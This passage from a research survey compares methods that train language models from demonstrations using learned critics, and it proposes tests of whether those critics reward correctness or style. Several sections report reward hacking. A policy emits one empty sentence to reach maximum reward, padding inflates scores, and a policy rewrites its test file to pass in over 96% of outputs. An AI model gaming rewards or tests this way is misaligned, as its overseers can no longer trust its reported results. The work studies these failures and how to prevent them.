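On paragraph revision, the two filters together add 5.9 points, more than the 3.5 points that R3 adds over a plain average of probabilities. (Xu and colleagues did not use requirements in finance, where the answers are short and checkable.)

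Xu and colleagues found that using the average log-probability as the reward did no better than no training on the two open-ended tasks. This seems to contradict Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding that log-probability is the most dependable choice, but the two groups measured different things. Xu and colleagues compared the answers that the models wrote. For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to the reference answer, which is almost what the reward trains the model to increase. Training can raise that probability without improving the answers the model writes.

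R3 uses one reference per question, so it also favours the expert's approach. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging the reward over several references, but they have not tried it. When they replaced the human references with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, training still helped, but the win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on paragraph revision and from 57.6% to 55.1% in medicine. They also acknowledge that a flawed trace can earn a high reward if it makes the reference more likely.

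### Learning reasoning from an expert's actions

Some experts produce no text at all. A poker solver computes how often to fold, call or raise in each position, but gives no reasons. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, treat the missing reasons as a latent variable, as RARO does with its traces, but they use no critic and no reinforcement learning. Each round of training has four steps:

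1. The policy sees a position and a rough description of the expert's play, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations of why that play is best.
2. The policy then chooses an action with each explanation in front of it, and also after four traces written without the hint.
3. The algorithm keeps up to two explanations that most increase the probability of the expert's actions, as long as they increase it at all.
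4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to write these explanations, followed by the expert's full set of action probabilities.

The score of an explanation z for an expert action y in position x is

Δ = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x).

If the policy would choose the expert's action with probability 0.2 without an explanation and 0.5 after reading one, Δ is log 2.5, or 0.92. An explanation that lowers the probability to 0.15 scores −0.29, and the algorithm drops it. The algorithm can keep two quite different explanations if both lead to the expert's action, so the filter doesn't favour one method.

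The full derivation multiplies exp(Δ) by a second factor, the probability of writing the explanation without the hint divided by the probability of writing it with the hint. Yang, Shi and colleagues leave this factor out because it is hard to compute, but it is the part that would penalise an explanation such as "a strong player folds here, so fold", which makes folding very likely but which the policy would seldom write unprompted. They found that explanations quoting the solver's exact numbers had lower average scores than those that didn't, which rules out the simplest kind of copying. However, in a variant that trained on the policy's own actions instead of the expert's, 93.6% of the explanations restated the expert's policy.

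They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on several games. Copying actions uses supervised fine-tuning on the solver's actions, with no trace. Expert iteration has the policy write traces without any hint and keeps those whose actions come closest to the solver's. The first four rows give exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win against the policy. The last row gives the three-player equivalent. Lower is better.

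| Game | Positions | Copying actions | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, small | 4,000 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc poker, medium | 47,000 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc poker, large | 80,000 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 25,000 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc | 14,000 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Copying was best in the two smaller two-player poker games, where the model could memorise the solver's table. LeAct was well ahead on the largest game and also did better on positions outside the training data. In Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion positions, it beat the copying model by 60 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 13). Both LeAct and expert iteration started from a model that had already trained on traces by a stronger language model, so the explanations did not come from the solver's actions alone.

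Much of LeAct's advantage comes from varied samples. On a simulated task in which a robot arm stacks cubes, its average attempt placed 35% of the cubes correctly, compared with 54% for the model it started from. But its best of 64 attempts averaged 89%, compared with 82% for the starting model. Without a way to pick the best attempt, a user would be better off with the starting model on this task.

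In poker, the expert's answer gives a probability for each legal action, so training doesn't push the policy away from a second good action. On the cube task, the expert gives only one action. An explanation earns full credit if it leads the policy to move the same cube to within a centimetre of the same place, and 0.1 if only the type of action matches. If the policy sensibly starts with a different cube, it gets almost no credit, as method B did.

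## Testing whether the reward tracks correctness or style

Six tests help show whether a critic has learned to recognise correct answers, sound reasoning or the expert's habits. The first four need only the critic and some traces to score, the fifth needs a small extra classifier, and the last needs a training run.

1. Score correct and incorrect traces for the same problem.
2. Correlate the scores with correctness and with features of format.
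3. Corrupt one step of a trace and keep its style.
4. Restyle a trace and keep its logic.
5. Train a classifier to recognise only the source of a text, as a control.
6. Train a policy on the reward and watch its accuracy.

The table gives the results that three idealised critics would produce when someone edits an expert's trace.

| Edit | Critic tracks answers | Critic tracks reasoning | Critic tracks style |
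|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer, same style | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
| One false step, final answer still right | No change | Score falls | No change |
| Same logic, different style | No change | No change | Score falls |

Only the edit that leaves the final answer right separates a critic that tracks answers from one that tracks reasoning.

### Right and wrong traces for one problem

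Fanconi and colleagues compared an R-AIRL critic's scores for correct and incorrect traces on MMLU-Pro. Correct traces scored far higher on average (t = 87.43). But this comparison pools traces from all the questions, so the gap could appear even if the critic can't tell correct from incorrect traces for the same question.

A critic can score correct traces higher than incorrect ones on average and still be useless for training with GRPO, which compares attempts only within a problem. Suppose a critic has learned only to recognise hard questions, so it gives +1 to every attempt at an easy question and −1 to every attempt at a hard one. If the policy gets nine of ten attempts right on the easy question and one of ten on the hard one, correct attempts average +0.8 and incorrect ones −0.8. The critic's AUROC, the chance that a random correct trace outscores a random incorrect one (with ties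 counting half), is 90%, even though all attempts at the same question get the same reward.

A better measure uses only problems on which the policy has both right and wrong attempts. Three right attempts and five wrong ones make 15 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. If the right attempt scores higher in 12 of them, the critic gets 80% for that problem. The final figure is the average over problems.

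Fanconi and colleagues don't give this figure, but their reranking results are indirect evidence because reranking compares attempts at the same question. On MMLU-Pro, choosing an attempt at random gave 53.5% accuracy, while letting the critic that produced the large t-value pick from 16 attempts gave 62.2%. Part of the reward gap therefore exists within single questions, but the pooled comparison can't show how much.

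### Correlation with correctness and with format

A critic can pass the first test by scoring format instead of correctness, because wrong attempts often differ in format from right ones. The next step is to record format features of each trace, such as its length and whether it has the required layout, and to correlate the critic's scores with these features and with correctness.

Fanconi and colleagues did this while varying how they labelled the training traces. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K with the interval reward. The first row below leaves answer agreement out of the labelling, and each later row adds something to the labelling. Calibration error is the average gap between the critic's probabilities and the actual share of good traces, so lower is better.

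| Labels | Policy accuracy (%) | Critic's AUROC (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31 | 62 | 8 |
| Answer agreement | 56 | 77 | 22 |
| Plus shifted numbers | 58 | 78 | 34 |
| Plus swapped numbers | 56 | 84 | 27 |
| Plus flipped operators | 56 | 85 | 31 |

The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.47 with it, and to 0.54 with all the corruptions. The correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with all the corruptions.

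Answer agreement made the biggest difference. This is evidence against the naive split, but it doesn't show that demonstrations alone can teach a critic correctness, because the expert's answers on GSM8K are also the answer key.

The corruptions improved the critic but not the policy. Much of the AUROC gain came with number swapping, which alters the final answer and so trains the critic to check it. Since AUROC here measures whether the critic recognises right answers, the gain is weak evidence that it judges the intermediate steps any better. Calibration also got worse as AUROC rose, so the scores became better for ranking traces but less reliable as probabilities.

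The reward's remaining correlation of 0.11 with format may be harmless. If well-formatted traces are correct slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.2, a critic that responded to format only through correctness would still show a correlation of 0.54 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11 with format. The earlier figure of 0.28 is too high to explain this way. Computing the correlation with format separately for correct and incorrect traces would settle the question.

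### One wrong step in an unchanged style

For the corruption test, Fanconi and colleagues took GSM8K solutions in which a fine-tuned policy had reached the right answer. In each, they swapped one operator or changed one number and left the final answer unchanged. The critic scored every token, and they took the largest drop between neighbouring tokens as the predicted position of the error. For example, if the scores are +0.8, +0.9, +0.7, −1.6, −1.4, the largest drop is 2.3, at the fourth token.

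The table gives the percentage of errors that this method located, with the rate expected by chance in brackets.

| Critic | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The highest figure, 86.1%, is 30.1 points above chance. Chance is high because the interval critic gives one score to each block of 15 tokens, so a random guess would hit the target more than half the time. The dense critics' results within one token are more impressive, at four to five times the chance rate.

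A serious weakness of these results is that flipped operators and altered numbers are also the errors that Fanconi and colleagues used to train the critics on GSM8K. The test therefore shows that the critics can find known kinds of error in new solutions, but not that they would notice a missed condition or a misread question.

The method also returns a position for every trace, even one without errors, because every sequence of varying scores has a sharpest fall. So it can't show whether a critic can tell if a trace contains an error. ProcessBench tests this by including correct solutions that the critic must identify as correct.

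One example hints that the critic responds to a broader range of errors. In a solution that the policy itself got wrong, the critic's score dropped at the line "12 − 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic in that line is correct, so the mistake must lie in how the policy applied it to the question. But this is a single example that Fanconi and colleagues chose to show.

A fairer test uses errors from another source. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to insert a plausible miscalculation, flipped sign or inverted piece of logic into the middle of a correct solution without changing its style. They reviewed 200 of the results by hand and found that 98% kept the style and all ended in a wrong answer. This is a good test of whether a critic detects wrong solutions, but a critic could pass it by checking only the last line. Fanconi and colleagues prevented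 this by keeping the final answer correct.

Another way to hold style constant is to edit the question and leave the trace alone. If the baker fills five trays instead of four, the expert's unchanged solution becomes wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) made edits of this kind to solutions from ProcessBench and tested two process reward models, which are critics trained to score the steps of a solution. Neither was trained adversarially on demonstrations, but the tests apply to any critic. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

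| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the trace | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

False assumptions barely changed the Skywork critic's scores. They changed the Qwen critic's scores a lot on average, but hardly at all for a substantial share of the altered traces. The Qwen critic also scored solutions almost as highly without the question, which suggests that it relies mainly on whether a trace is consistent with itself and with any numbers in the question. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but those results are hard to use because they are reported inconsistently. They write that Skywork penalised the mismatch more, but their averages show a larger penalty from Qwen (0.32 against 0.20).

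### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A critic can pass the tests on correctness even if its scores don't depend on how a solution reaches its answer. To test whether it rewards sound reasoning, researchers need traces that end in the right answer but differ in the quality of their reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* provides two measures that can help sort these traces.

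The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), estimates how much the trace changes the model's answer. It cuts the trace after each token k and forces the model to answer at that point. With p_k for the probability of the model's final answer given the first k tokens, and T for the length of the trace, the measure is

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 0.37 for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If p_k stays at 0.1 for the first half of a trace and at 0.9 for the second half, CIR is 0.18. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything, and this never changes, CIR is zero and the trace is decoration.

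The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), removes the final answer from the trace and has another model, GPT-4o mini, work it out twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Attempt A at the baker's problem subtracts 20 from the 48 rolls that four trays make, so the model would answer 28 both times. Attempt B's working alone leads to 26, but given the question as well, the model may well correct the multiplication and answer 28, and SR would be 0.

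Training a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a verifier on 40 reasoning tasks improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without a reasoning trace reached similar accuracy. On the others, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by about 18 points.

Answer agreement has the same weakness as the verifier here, since it also counts vague traces with the right answer as good. R-AIRL's expert traces and damaged copies counteract this, but how strongly is unknown. A direct test would take only traces with right answers, split them by SR or by human judgement, and check whether the critic scores the better group higher. The closest test Fanconi and colleagues run is error localisation, where the faulty traces keep the right answer. But it measures where the score falls, not whether the whole trace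 scores below the undamaged original.

Fine-tuning the model on a few expert traces before reinforcement learning considerably improved both CIR and SR. The researchers tested this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. They fine-tuned the model on traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers, and then trained it with the verifier. The figures are approximate values at the end of training.

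| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Adding CIR or SR to the verifier's reward also worked and needed no demonstrations. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. SR still rose when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question from the traces before scoring, so the gain did not come only from the policy copying the question. Neither measure guarantees sound reasoning. For example, a clear, decisive trace that misreads the question can have a high CIR.

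### The same logic in a different style

The reverse of the corruption test changes a trace's style but keeps its reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase solutions, lengthen or shorten them, and reorder parts of sentences. GPT-4o then checked that the logic was unchanged, and people reviewed cases where the score changed by more than 0.5. Neither critic's average score changed by more than 0.04, suggesting that wording has little effect on their scores.

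Shihab and colleagues found larger effects when they changed the structure of solutions instead of the wording. They made three kinds of edit:

- **Added steps** restate or re-check something the solution has already established.
- **Reordered steps** change places only where no step depends on the other.
- **Confidence words** such as "clearly" or "by definition" add emphasis and nothing else.

They measured the correlation between the critic's score and correctness on 4,687 solutions to math problems, before and after each edit. The last three columns give the drop in that correlation.

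| Critic | Correlation before | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, asked to judge the steps | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

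RLHFlow's critic looks robust only because its scores already had little to do with correctness. The Llama model, which had no special training as a critic, lost almost nothing. Random filler text caused a drop of only 0.012 for Math-Shepherd, so extra text alone doesn't explain its larger losses.

A small average change can hide this kind of sensitivity. Reordering raised Math-Shepherd's mean score by 0.021, but 32.8% of solutions gained more than a tenth of their original score. The restyling test should therefore measure the spread of the changes as well as their mean.

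For critics that average their step scores, Shihab and colleagues derive when padding pays. If a solution has k steps with mean score r̄, and someone adds m steps with mean score r̄′, the total score changes by

m/(k + m) · (r̄′ − r̄).

Padding a solution raises its average score whenever the added steps score above the existing average. The same is true of R-AIRL's dense reward, except that it averages over tokens instead of steps.

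They also model reordering as random noise independent of correctness. Under that model, the correlation shrinks by a factor of σ/√(σ² + σ_η²), where σ is the spread of the original scores and σ_η is the spread of the noise. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, σ_η would have to be about 1.3 times σ. But their plot of the scores doesn't fit the model well. Scores rose for incorrect solutions and stayed roughly the same for correct ones, so the change depended on correctness. This is worse than noise because it narrows the gap that a policy is supposed to learn from.

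Some of the drop may be justified. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged that 11.3% of the reordered ones had invalid reasoning, for instance because a step now came before something it depended on. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but the unchecked solutions could include similar ones.

### A classifier that recognises only the source

If a simple classifier can predict a critic's training labels from style alone, the critic had no need to learn anything else. To find out, one trains a separate model to guess the author of a text and restricts what it can read. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, sets out several such controls for a student model that copies a teacher:

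- **Prompt only.** The classifier should do no better than chance, because both models answered the same prompts. A higher accuracy means that the data leak the label.
- **Response only.** Success here points to habits of length, layout or phrasing that don't depend on the question.
- **Prompt and response.** This tests whether the response looks like the teacher's in context.
- **Both responses side by side.** A judge model picks the teacher's response, then picks again with the order swapped. Only verdicts that survive the swap count.

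Hasan measures success by the advantage, |accuracy − 0.5|. The results cover the last two controls for a Qwen student model with half a billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on 4,000 replies from a three-billion-parameter teacher. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Control | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response, DistilBERT classifier | 77.8 | 59.8 |
| Prompt and response, RoBERTa classifier | 58.4 | 55.3 |
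| Side by side, Llama judge | 65.8 | 58.1 |

DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small language models often used as classifiers, differed in accuracy by 19 points on the same texts before fine-tuning. A control near chance may therefore mean only that the classifier was weak, so trying more than one is worthwhile. The side-by-side judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 64% of pairs before fine-tuning and 53% after, so a pairwise critic like RARO's also needs to be checked with the order swapped. The differences that remained after fine-tuning were clearest on prompts about style and format, on noisy or reworded prompts, and on technical questions.

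A critic has to beat the source-only controls. With R-AIRL's labels, these controls are often well above 50% accurate, because style alone predicts most of the labels when few of the policy's attempts reach the expert's answer.

In a mathematical trace, a source classifier that sees only the response could in principle spot an error such as "4 × 12 = 46", so it could succeed without relying on style. Replacing every number with a placeholder removes that possibility. One can then compare how the critic and the classifier rank correct traces. If the rankings are similar, the critic is probably rewarding the source.

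### Training a policy on the reward

Text written without regard to the critic may not contain the tricks that would fool it, but training a policy on the critic's scores rewards those tricks. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

With Skywork's small critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, which is about one problem. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers changed the style of its solutions to AIME 2025 problems and scored them again.

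| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% can't reflect much better mathematics either, because accuracy stayed so low. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

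Skywork's larger critic had lost only 0.02 when ordinary solutions were rephrased. The comparison is rough because the two critics differ in size, but a critic that passes the restyling test before training may fail it afterwards, so it makes sense to repeat the test on text from the trained policy.

The Qwen critic failed in another way. Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This critic looks for the first wrong step, and the sentence contains none. None of the earlier tests would have caught this, since they all start from real attempts at a solution. Adding empty and evasive answers to the first test would take almost no extra work.

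The experiment was a harsh test because AIME problems are so hard for a model of this size that it had almost no way to raise its reward by solving them. R-AIRL's rewards also sometimes rose without the answers improving, but its sparse critic improved accuracy on GSM8K, which is much easier. A fair test would use problems that the policy sometimes solves, and compare the reward with accuracy on held-out questions throughout training.

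### Leaving correctness to a verifier

If a critic turns out to measure style, it can still be useful as long as something else checks correctness. This is the idea of *Right in the Right Way*, from July 2026, which multiplies the two rewards:

R = V(y) · D(φ(y), x).

V is 1 if the output y passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. D is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the output, and φ(y) is the part or summary of the output that the discriminator receives as input. A wrong output gets no reward, however high D is.

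The discriminator never trains on policy outputs that fail the verifier, because its scores don't affect the reward for those outputs. If it did train on them, it could also learn to separate broken code from human code without learning what makes working code look human.

If this scheme used the logit of D, as R-AIRL does, a correct output that looks unlike human work would earn less than a wrong one, because its logit is negative and wrong outputs earn 0. The probability D avoids this because it is always between 0 and 1.

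The gate still does little to protect correct but unusual solutions. Suppose two of four attempts at a problem are correct, one with D = 0.9 and the other with D = 0.05. The rewards are 0.9, 0.05, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.24. The method subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.66, −0.19, −0.24 and −0.24. Training therefore discourages the unusual correct solution almost as strongly as the wrong ones.

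One experiment trains a policy on the discriminator's reward alone, which tests what a discriminator learns from authorship. The task was to fix bugs in Python programs, with about 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. With the discriminator alone, a seven-billion-parameter policy learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but the share of programs that passed their tests didn't rise. The verifier alone raised that share, but the policy tended to rewrite whole programs. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits close to human ones in size.

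The discriminator alone also did not improve accuracy much on Countdown puzzles, whereas a policy trained with Cai and colleagues' critic learned to solve similar puzzles without a verifier. This discriminator gives a score without the written reasoning that their critic relied on, and that difference probably matters a good deal.

The Countdown experiment also tested whether the policy would cheat. The policy had to return both its solution and the file that tests it, so it could pass by altering the test. Training on the verifier after supervised fine-tuning led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs. With the combined reward, the rate was 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Cheating appeared around step 30 in this run but then faded, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise altered tests as the policy's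 work.

Multiplying the rewards was essential here. If the discriminator gives an altered test D = 0.02, the product is 0.02, but the sum would be 1.02, which is more than an honest failure could receive.

The reward also depends on what the discriminator reads. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. Giving it short summaries of plot, character and style instead made training steadier. On the bug-fixing and Countdown tasks, φ removes the reasoning trace, so the reward doesn't measure how the policy reached its solution. Letting the discriminator read the trace might not help, because it could still favour attempt B over attempt A at the baker's problem.

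## Comparing the result with supervised fine-tuning

Training against a critic requires a second model, a reinforcement learning loop and a lot of tuning, none of which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs to learn from the same demonstrations. The critic-trained policy does better in most published comparisons, but several of the SFT baselines are weak, and some of the gains come from answer keys instead of demonstrations.

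### Why a learned reward could win, and why it might not

A policy can learn to recover from mistakes by practicing on its own text. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token of a 200-token solution. If it never recovers, about 114 of the 200 tokens are off course on average. If it recovers after about ten tokens, the number falls to about 17. SFT can teach recovery too, but only if the expert's text contains mistakes and corrections, as the long traces of reasoning models often do.

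A critic can also suit a student that cannot copy its teacher exactly. For example, a teacher might answer 2 half the time and 8 the other half, while the student can only produce one cluster of neighbouring numbers. SFT penalises the student heavily for giving low probability to any of the teacher's answers, so the student spreads its answers around 5, which the teacher never gives. A critic scores 5 low, so the student settles on 2 or 8. Ye and colleagues found the same contrast in a toy experiment with ten possible outputs.

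Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning use the same demonstrations here and often have the same optimum, a policy that writes each solution as often as the expert does. With a fixed likelihood-ratio reward and a penalty weight of 1, reinforcement learning reproduces the fine-tuned model. So when a critic-trained policy outperforms the fine-tuned model, the cause may be practice, but it may also be information that SFT did not have, or a poor SFT run.

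### When the demonstrations contain reasoning

Fanconi and colleagues fine-tuned three policies on expert traces and compared them with the same policies trained by R-AIRL. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions solved. The R-AIRL column shows results with the sparse reward, and the verifier column shows results from GRPO training on the answer key.

| Dataset | Policy | SFT | R-AIRL | Verifier | R-AIRL minus SFT |
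|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 | +15.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 | +13.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 | −3.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 | +1.7 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 | +1.7 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 | −1.9 |
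| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 | +1.5 |

Fanconi and colleagues' main claim is that R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of nine settings, using the best of its three reward densities in each setting. That count is weak evidence because, if SFT and all three versions of R-AIRL were equally good, an R-AIRL version would come out best by chance in about three-quarters of settings, or nearly seven of nine. Comparing SFT with only the sparse-reward version is fairer, and that version also wins in seven of nine settings. If the two were equally good, the sparse-reward version would win at least seven about 9% of the time.

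The sizes of the gains are more informative than their number. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so a difference under three points could easily be noise. By that standard, R-AIRL clearly beats SFT on GSM8K, clearly loses to it once (Llama on MMLU-Pro), and roughly ties with it in the other five settings.

GSM8K may favour R-AIRL for two reasons. Its human-written solutions are short, and SFT trains a chat model to copy that style, which probably disrupts the model more than copying the model-written traces of the other two datasets. GSM8K also has no multiple-choice options, so fewer lucky guesses end up among R-AIRL's good examples.

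The accuracy of the untrained policies would help distinguish these explanations, but Fanconi and colleagues don't report it. If the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved more than 70.1% of GSM8K, SFT made it worse, and that drop accounts for part of R-AIRL's 15.7-point lead. If it solved far less, SFT helped and R-AIRL helped much more.

They also tested the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on AIME, a 30-problem competition, where no method scored above 5%. SFT scored 3.45% on the 2024 problems and 3.12% on the 2025 problems, while the three versions of R-AIRL scored between 2.17% and 4.30%. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so these results are too coarse to rank the methods by.

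Wu and colleagues do report untrained scores, which are higher than those of their SFT baseline. They call this baseline behavioural cloning and train it on traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | Maths, 3B | Coding, 3B | Maths, 4B | Coding, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
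| Verifier | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| SFT, then verifier | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

SFT made both policies worse on average in both fields. The three-billion-parameter policy improved on MATH-500, from 46.0% to 52.0%, but got worse on the other four mathematics benchmarks. Starting verifier training from the fine-tuned model did no better than starting from the original one. These results could mean that cloning the traces from 7,000 problems harms such models, or that the SFT run was badly tuned. Wu and colleagues used rePIRL's settings, chosen for reinforcement learning, where a baseline had no defaults. Either way, SFT is a weak baseline here because it left the policies worse on average than before training.

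The comparison with SFT also overstates how much the demonstrations contribute. At three billion parameters, rePIRL beats SFT by 12.9 points in mathematics, but training on the verifier without demonstrations beats it by 11.1. The main rePIRL runs include the verifier's grade in the reward, so the critic's contribution is closer to the remaining 1.8 points. At four billion parameters, this difference is 3.2 points in mathematics. In coding, it is 3.6 points at three billion parameters and 4.3 at four billion.

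(Wu and colleagues' text puts the 1.8-point gain at 2.8. An ablation table in their appendix lists lower scores for the verifier-only run, which average 30.7, and the larger figure may come from there.)

Those scores come from a single most-likely answer to each problem (greedy decoding). When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and averaged the results, which reduces noise, rePIRL's lead over verifier training in mathematics shrank to 0.7 points for the smaller policy and 1.2 for the larger. They did not repeat this for coding, where the gains under greedy decoding were larger.

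### When the demonstrations are bare answers

RARO's lead over SFT is larger and more consistent, but Cai and colleagues put the SFT baseline at a disadvantage by training it only on questions and final answers, even for DeepMath, which includes reasoning traces. The SFT policy therefore learned to answer without reasoning first, while the RARO policy could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering.

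The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the "rationales" column, the untrained policy wrote an explanation for each expert answer, and SFT then trained the policy on both. For the "likelihood" column, reinforcement learning rewarded traces that made the expert's answer more likely.

| Task and policy size | Untrained | SFT | Rationales | Likelihood | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
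| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

At seven billion parameters, RARO beats SFT by 15.2 points. But SFT scored slightly below the untrained model, so almost any training that preserved the model's reasoning might have beaten it. RARO leads the best alternative without a verifier by 8.2 points at seven billion parameters, 6.0 at three billion and 3.6 at 1.5 billion. The gains at the two larger sizes are still substantial, at three to four times the standard error of a single score.

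The Countdown results suggest that much of RARO's advantage comes from being able to reason at length. SFT solved 40.7% of the puzzles at every token limit, as one would expect of a policy that writes only an expression. RARO solved fewer than SFT with a limit of 256 tokens (33.1%) and about the same with 512 (40.9%). It pulled ahead only with longer limits, reaching 54.4% at 2,048 tokens and 61.3% at 4,096. Cai and colleagues point to the way RARO tries, checks and abandons combinations, which the SFT policy never does. The SFT policy could hardly have learned to do this from training data that contained no intermediate reasoning.

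RARO still has a real advantage when the demonstrations lack reasoning, because its critic reads only answers and leaves the policy free to find its own way of reasoning. SFT has no traces to copy in that case, and if the policy writes its own explanations of the expert's answers, they may be poor. For DeepMath, though, traces were available. Comparing RARO with SFT on the traces would be more useful to someone who has such a dataset, but Cai and colleagues did not do this.

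Poetry is the task in the paper closest to the intended use, because it has no verifier. GPT-5 scored the poems out of 100.

| Policy size | SFT, score | RARO, score | SFT, wins against published poem | RARO, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.7 | 67.8 | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3B | 57.4 | 71.9 | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7B | 65.4 | 77.3 | 5.9% | 25.0% |

SFT improved on the untrained policies here, so it is a sounder baseline than in mathematics, and RARO beat it by 12 to 15 points. The weak point is that GPT-5 is the only judge for both measures and also wrote the prompts given to the policies. A policy that learned to plan around the themes in a GPT-5 prompt may score higher with GPT-5 than it would with a reader of poetry.

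### When the aim is to copy a chat model

Ye and colleagues compared GAD with SFT, training on the same GPT-5 Chat replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, GAD scored higher than SFT for all five students on all four sets of prompts. On Dolly, a set of prompts unlike the training data, SFT left all three Qwen students slightly worse than before training, while GAD improved them. In almost all human comparisons, people preferred GAD's reply more than half the time and the other reply less than 30% of the time.

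Ye and colleagues counted the short word sequences that each student's replies shared with those of the teacher, GPT-5 Chat. The SFT student shared more of them than the GAD student but got lower scores from the judge, GPT-4o. So SFT was better at reproducing the teacher's phrasing, while GAD's critic, which evaluates whole replies, taught the student something else that earned higher scores.

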